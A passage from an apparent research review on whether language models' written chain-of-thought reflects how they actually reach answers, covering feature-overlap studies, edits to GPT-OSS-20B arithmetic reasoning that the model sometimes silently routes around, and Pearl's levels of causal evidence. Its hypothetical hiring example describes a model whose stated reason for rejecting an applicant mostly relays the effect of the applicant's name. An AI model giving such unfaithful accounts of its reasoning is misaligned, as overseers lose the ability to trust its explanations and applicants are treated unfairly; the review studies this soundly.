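Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* by using the same autoencoder for both conditions. They asked five models to answer questions directly and again after writing a CoT, and recorded which features were active when each model answered. They then removed the features active in both conditions from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

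Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active features, while removing random unshared features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted how far the probability fell. Among cases with above-median similarity between the two sets of activations, 54 per cent had an above-median effect, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Some features with large effects also had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

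This is good evidence that the same features support the answer in both conditions, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning had any effect. A model that worked out its answer from the question and then wrote an explanation that didn't affect it could also have the same features active both times. Wang and colleagues also kept only cases where the two answers agreed, to avoid mixing faithfulness with gains in accuracy, but this removed the cases where writing the reasoning most clearly made a difference.

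### When a test changes what the model does

A model may rely on a line of reasoning in ordinary runs but stop relying on it once someone edits it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using GPT-OSS-20B and sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 transcripts in the same format so that the steps could be compared across runs.

In 111 + 435, for example, the reasoning first adds 400 to get 511 and then writes 511 + 30 = 541. Kang and colleagues changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641. The model followed the edit 39.3 per cent of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it kept the original total about half the time.

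When the model was free to continue after an edit, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it. In other runs, it worked around the error without mentioning it. For example, after an edit to the sum 252 + 175, the model continued with "252 + 500 − 325", which gives the correct total of 427.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the edits made the model shift its attention elsewhere. For one addition step, they repeated the edit while forcing the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs on other sums. The model followed the edit 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was free to change. With attention patterns from other edited runs, the figure was 14.7 per cent, so forcing a pattern on the model did not by itself produce the increase.

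This suggests that simple text edits can greatly underestimate how much a model normally uses a line. The result comes from one step of an easy task, and the other steps mostly showed weaker patterns. Forcing attention is also an intervention, so the 73.3 per cent figure doesn't directly measure ordinary runs. Napa and colleagues found that models rarely report altered reasoning, but a model's attention can shift even if the model can't report anything.

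Whether the edit changed the mechanism depends on the variables. If the variables are text, the mechanism is unchanged, because the same network computes the next token from the edited line as from the original. That function gives the line less weight in some contexts than in others. In a graph that includes attention, the edit affects the next token both by supplying a different number and by changing which tokens the model attends to.

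### Matching the claim to the evidence

With so many possible variables and tests, researchers can easily claim more than an experiment supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state exactly which quantity they are estimating and match each claim to one of Pearl's three levels of evidence: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations, that is evidence that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence that they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse on a particular occasion when it complied.

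Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. They caution that this is partly due to loose terminology, since a word such as "encodes" can be read causally even if the writer didn't intend that.

They also warn against treating a sufficient cause as the only one, because if changing one set of activations changes the output, changing another set may do the same. Autoencoder features raise a similar doubt, because several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well. Wang and colleagues found that their results for individual questions correlated above 0.8 when they varied the size and sparsity of the dictionary. This suggests that their measure doesn't depend heavily on those choices, but it doesn't show that any particular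 feature is the right variable.

The same approach separates the claim that reasoning text affects the answer from the claim that the stated reason is the real one. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and writes that the applicant lacks experience. The table shows what would support each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rejections tend to come with this reason | Logged transcripts |
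| The sentence affects the decision | Changing the sentence, with the résumé fixed, changes the rejection rate |
| The sentence made the difference in this run | Rerunning without the sentence but with the same random numbers changes the decision |
| Lack of experience is the real reason | Adding experience to the résumé changes the decision, and changing unrelated details does not |

The second claim can be true when the last is false. Suppose that deleting the sentence lowers the rejection rate from 80 to 40 per cent. Adding five years of experience to the résumé changes neither the sentence nor the 80 per cent rejection rate. But when only the applicant's name is changed, the model stops writing the sentence and the rejection rate falls to 30 per cent. The sentence affects the decision, but it mostly passes on the effect of the name.

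The last claim can also be true when the second is false, as in nostalgebraist's case of a model that reasons internally and then transcribes that reasoning accurately. Kang and colleagues similarly distinguish causing an answer from justifying it. Someone who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 can still write out valid steps that didn't produce the answer.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is less of a problem for text, because an investigator can replay a run using the sampler's saved random numbers, as Chatzi and colleagues do.

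Changing the résumé can refute a stated reason more easily than it can confirm one. Even if experience affects the decision and the name does not, the applicant's postcode might also affect it without appearing in the model's stated reasoning.
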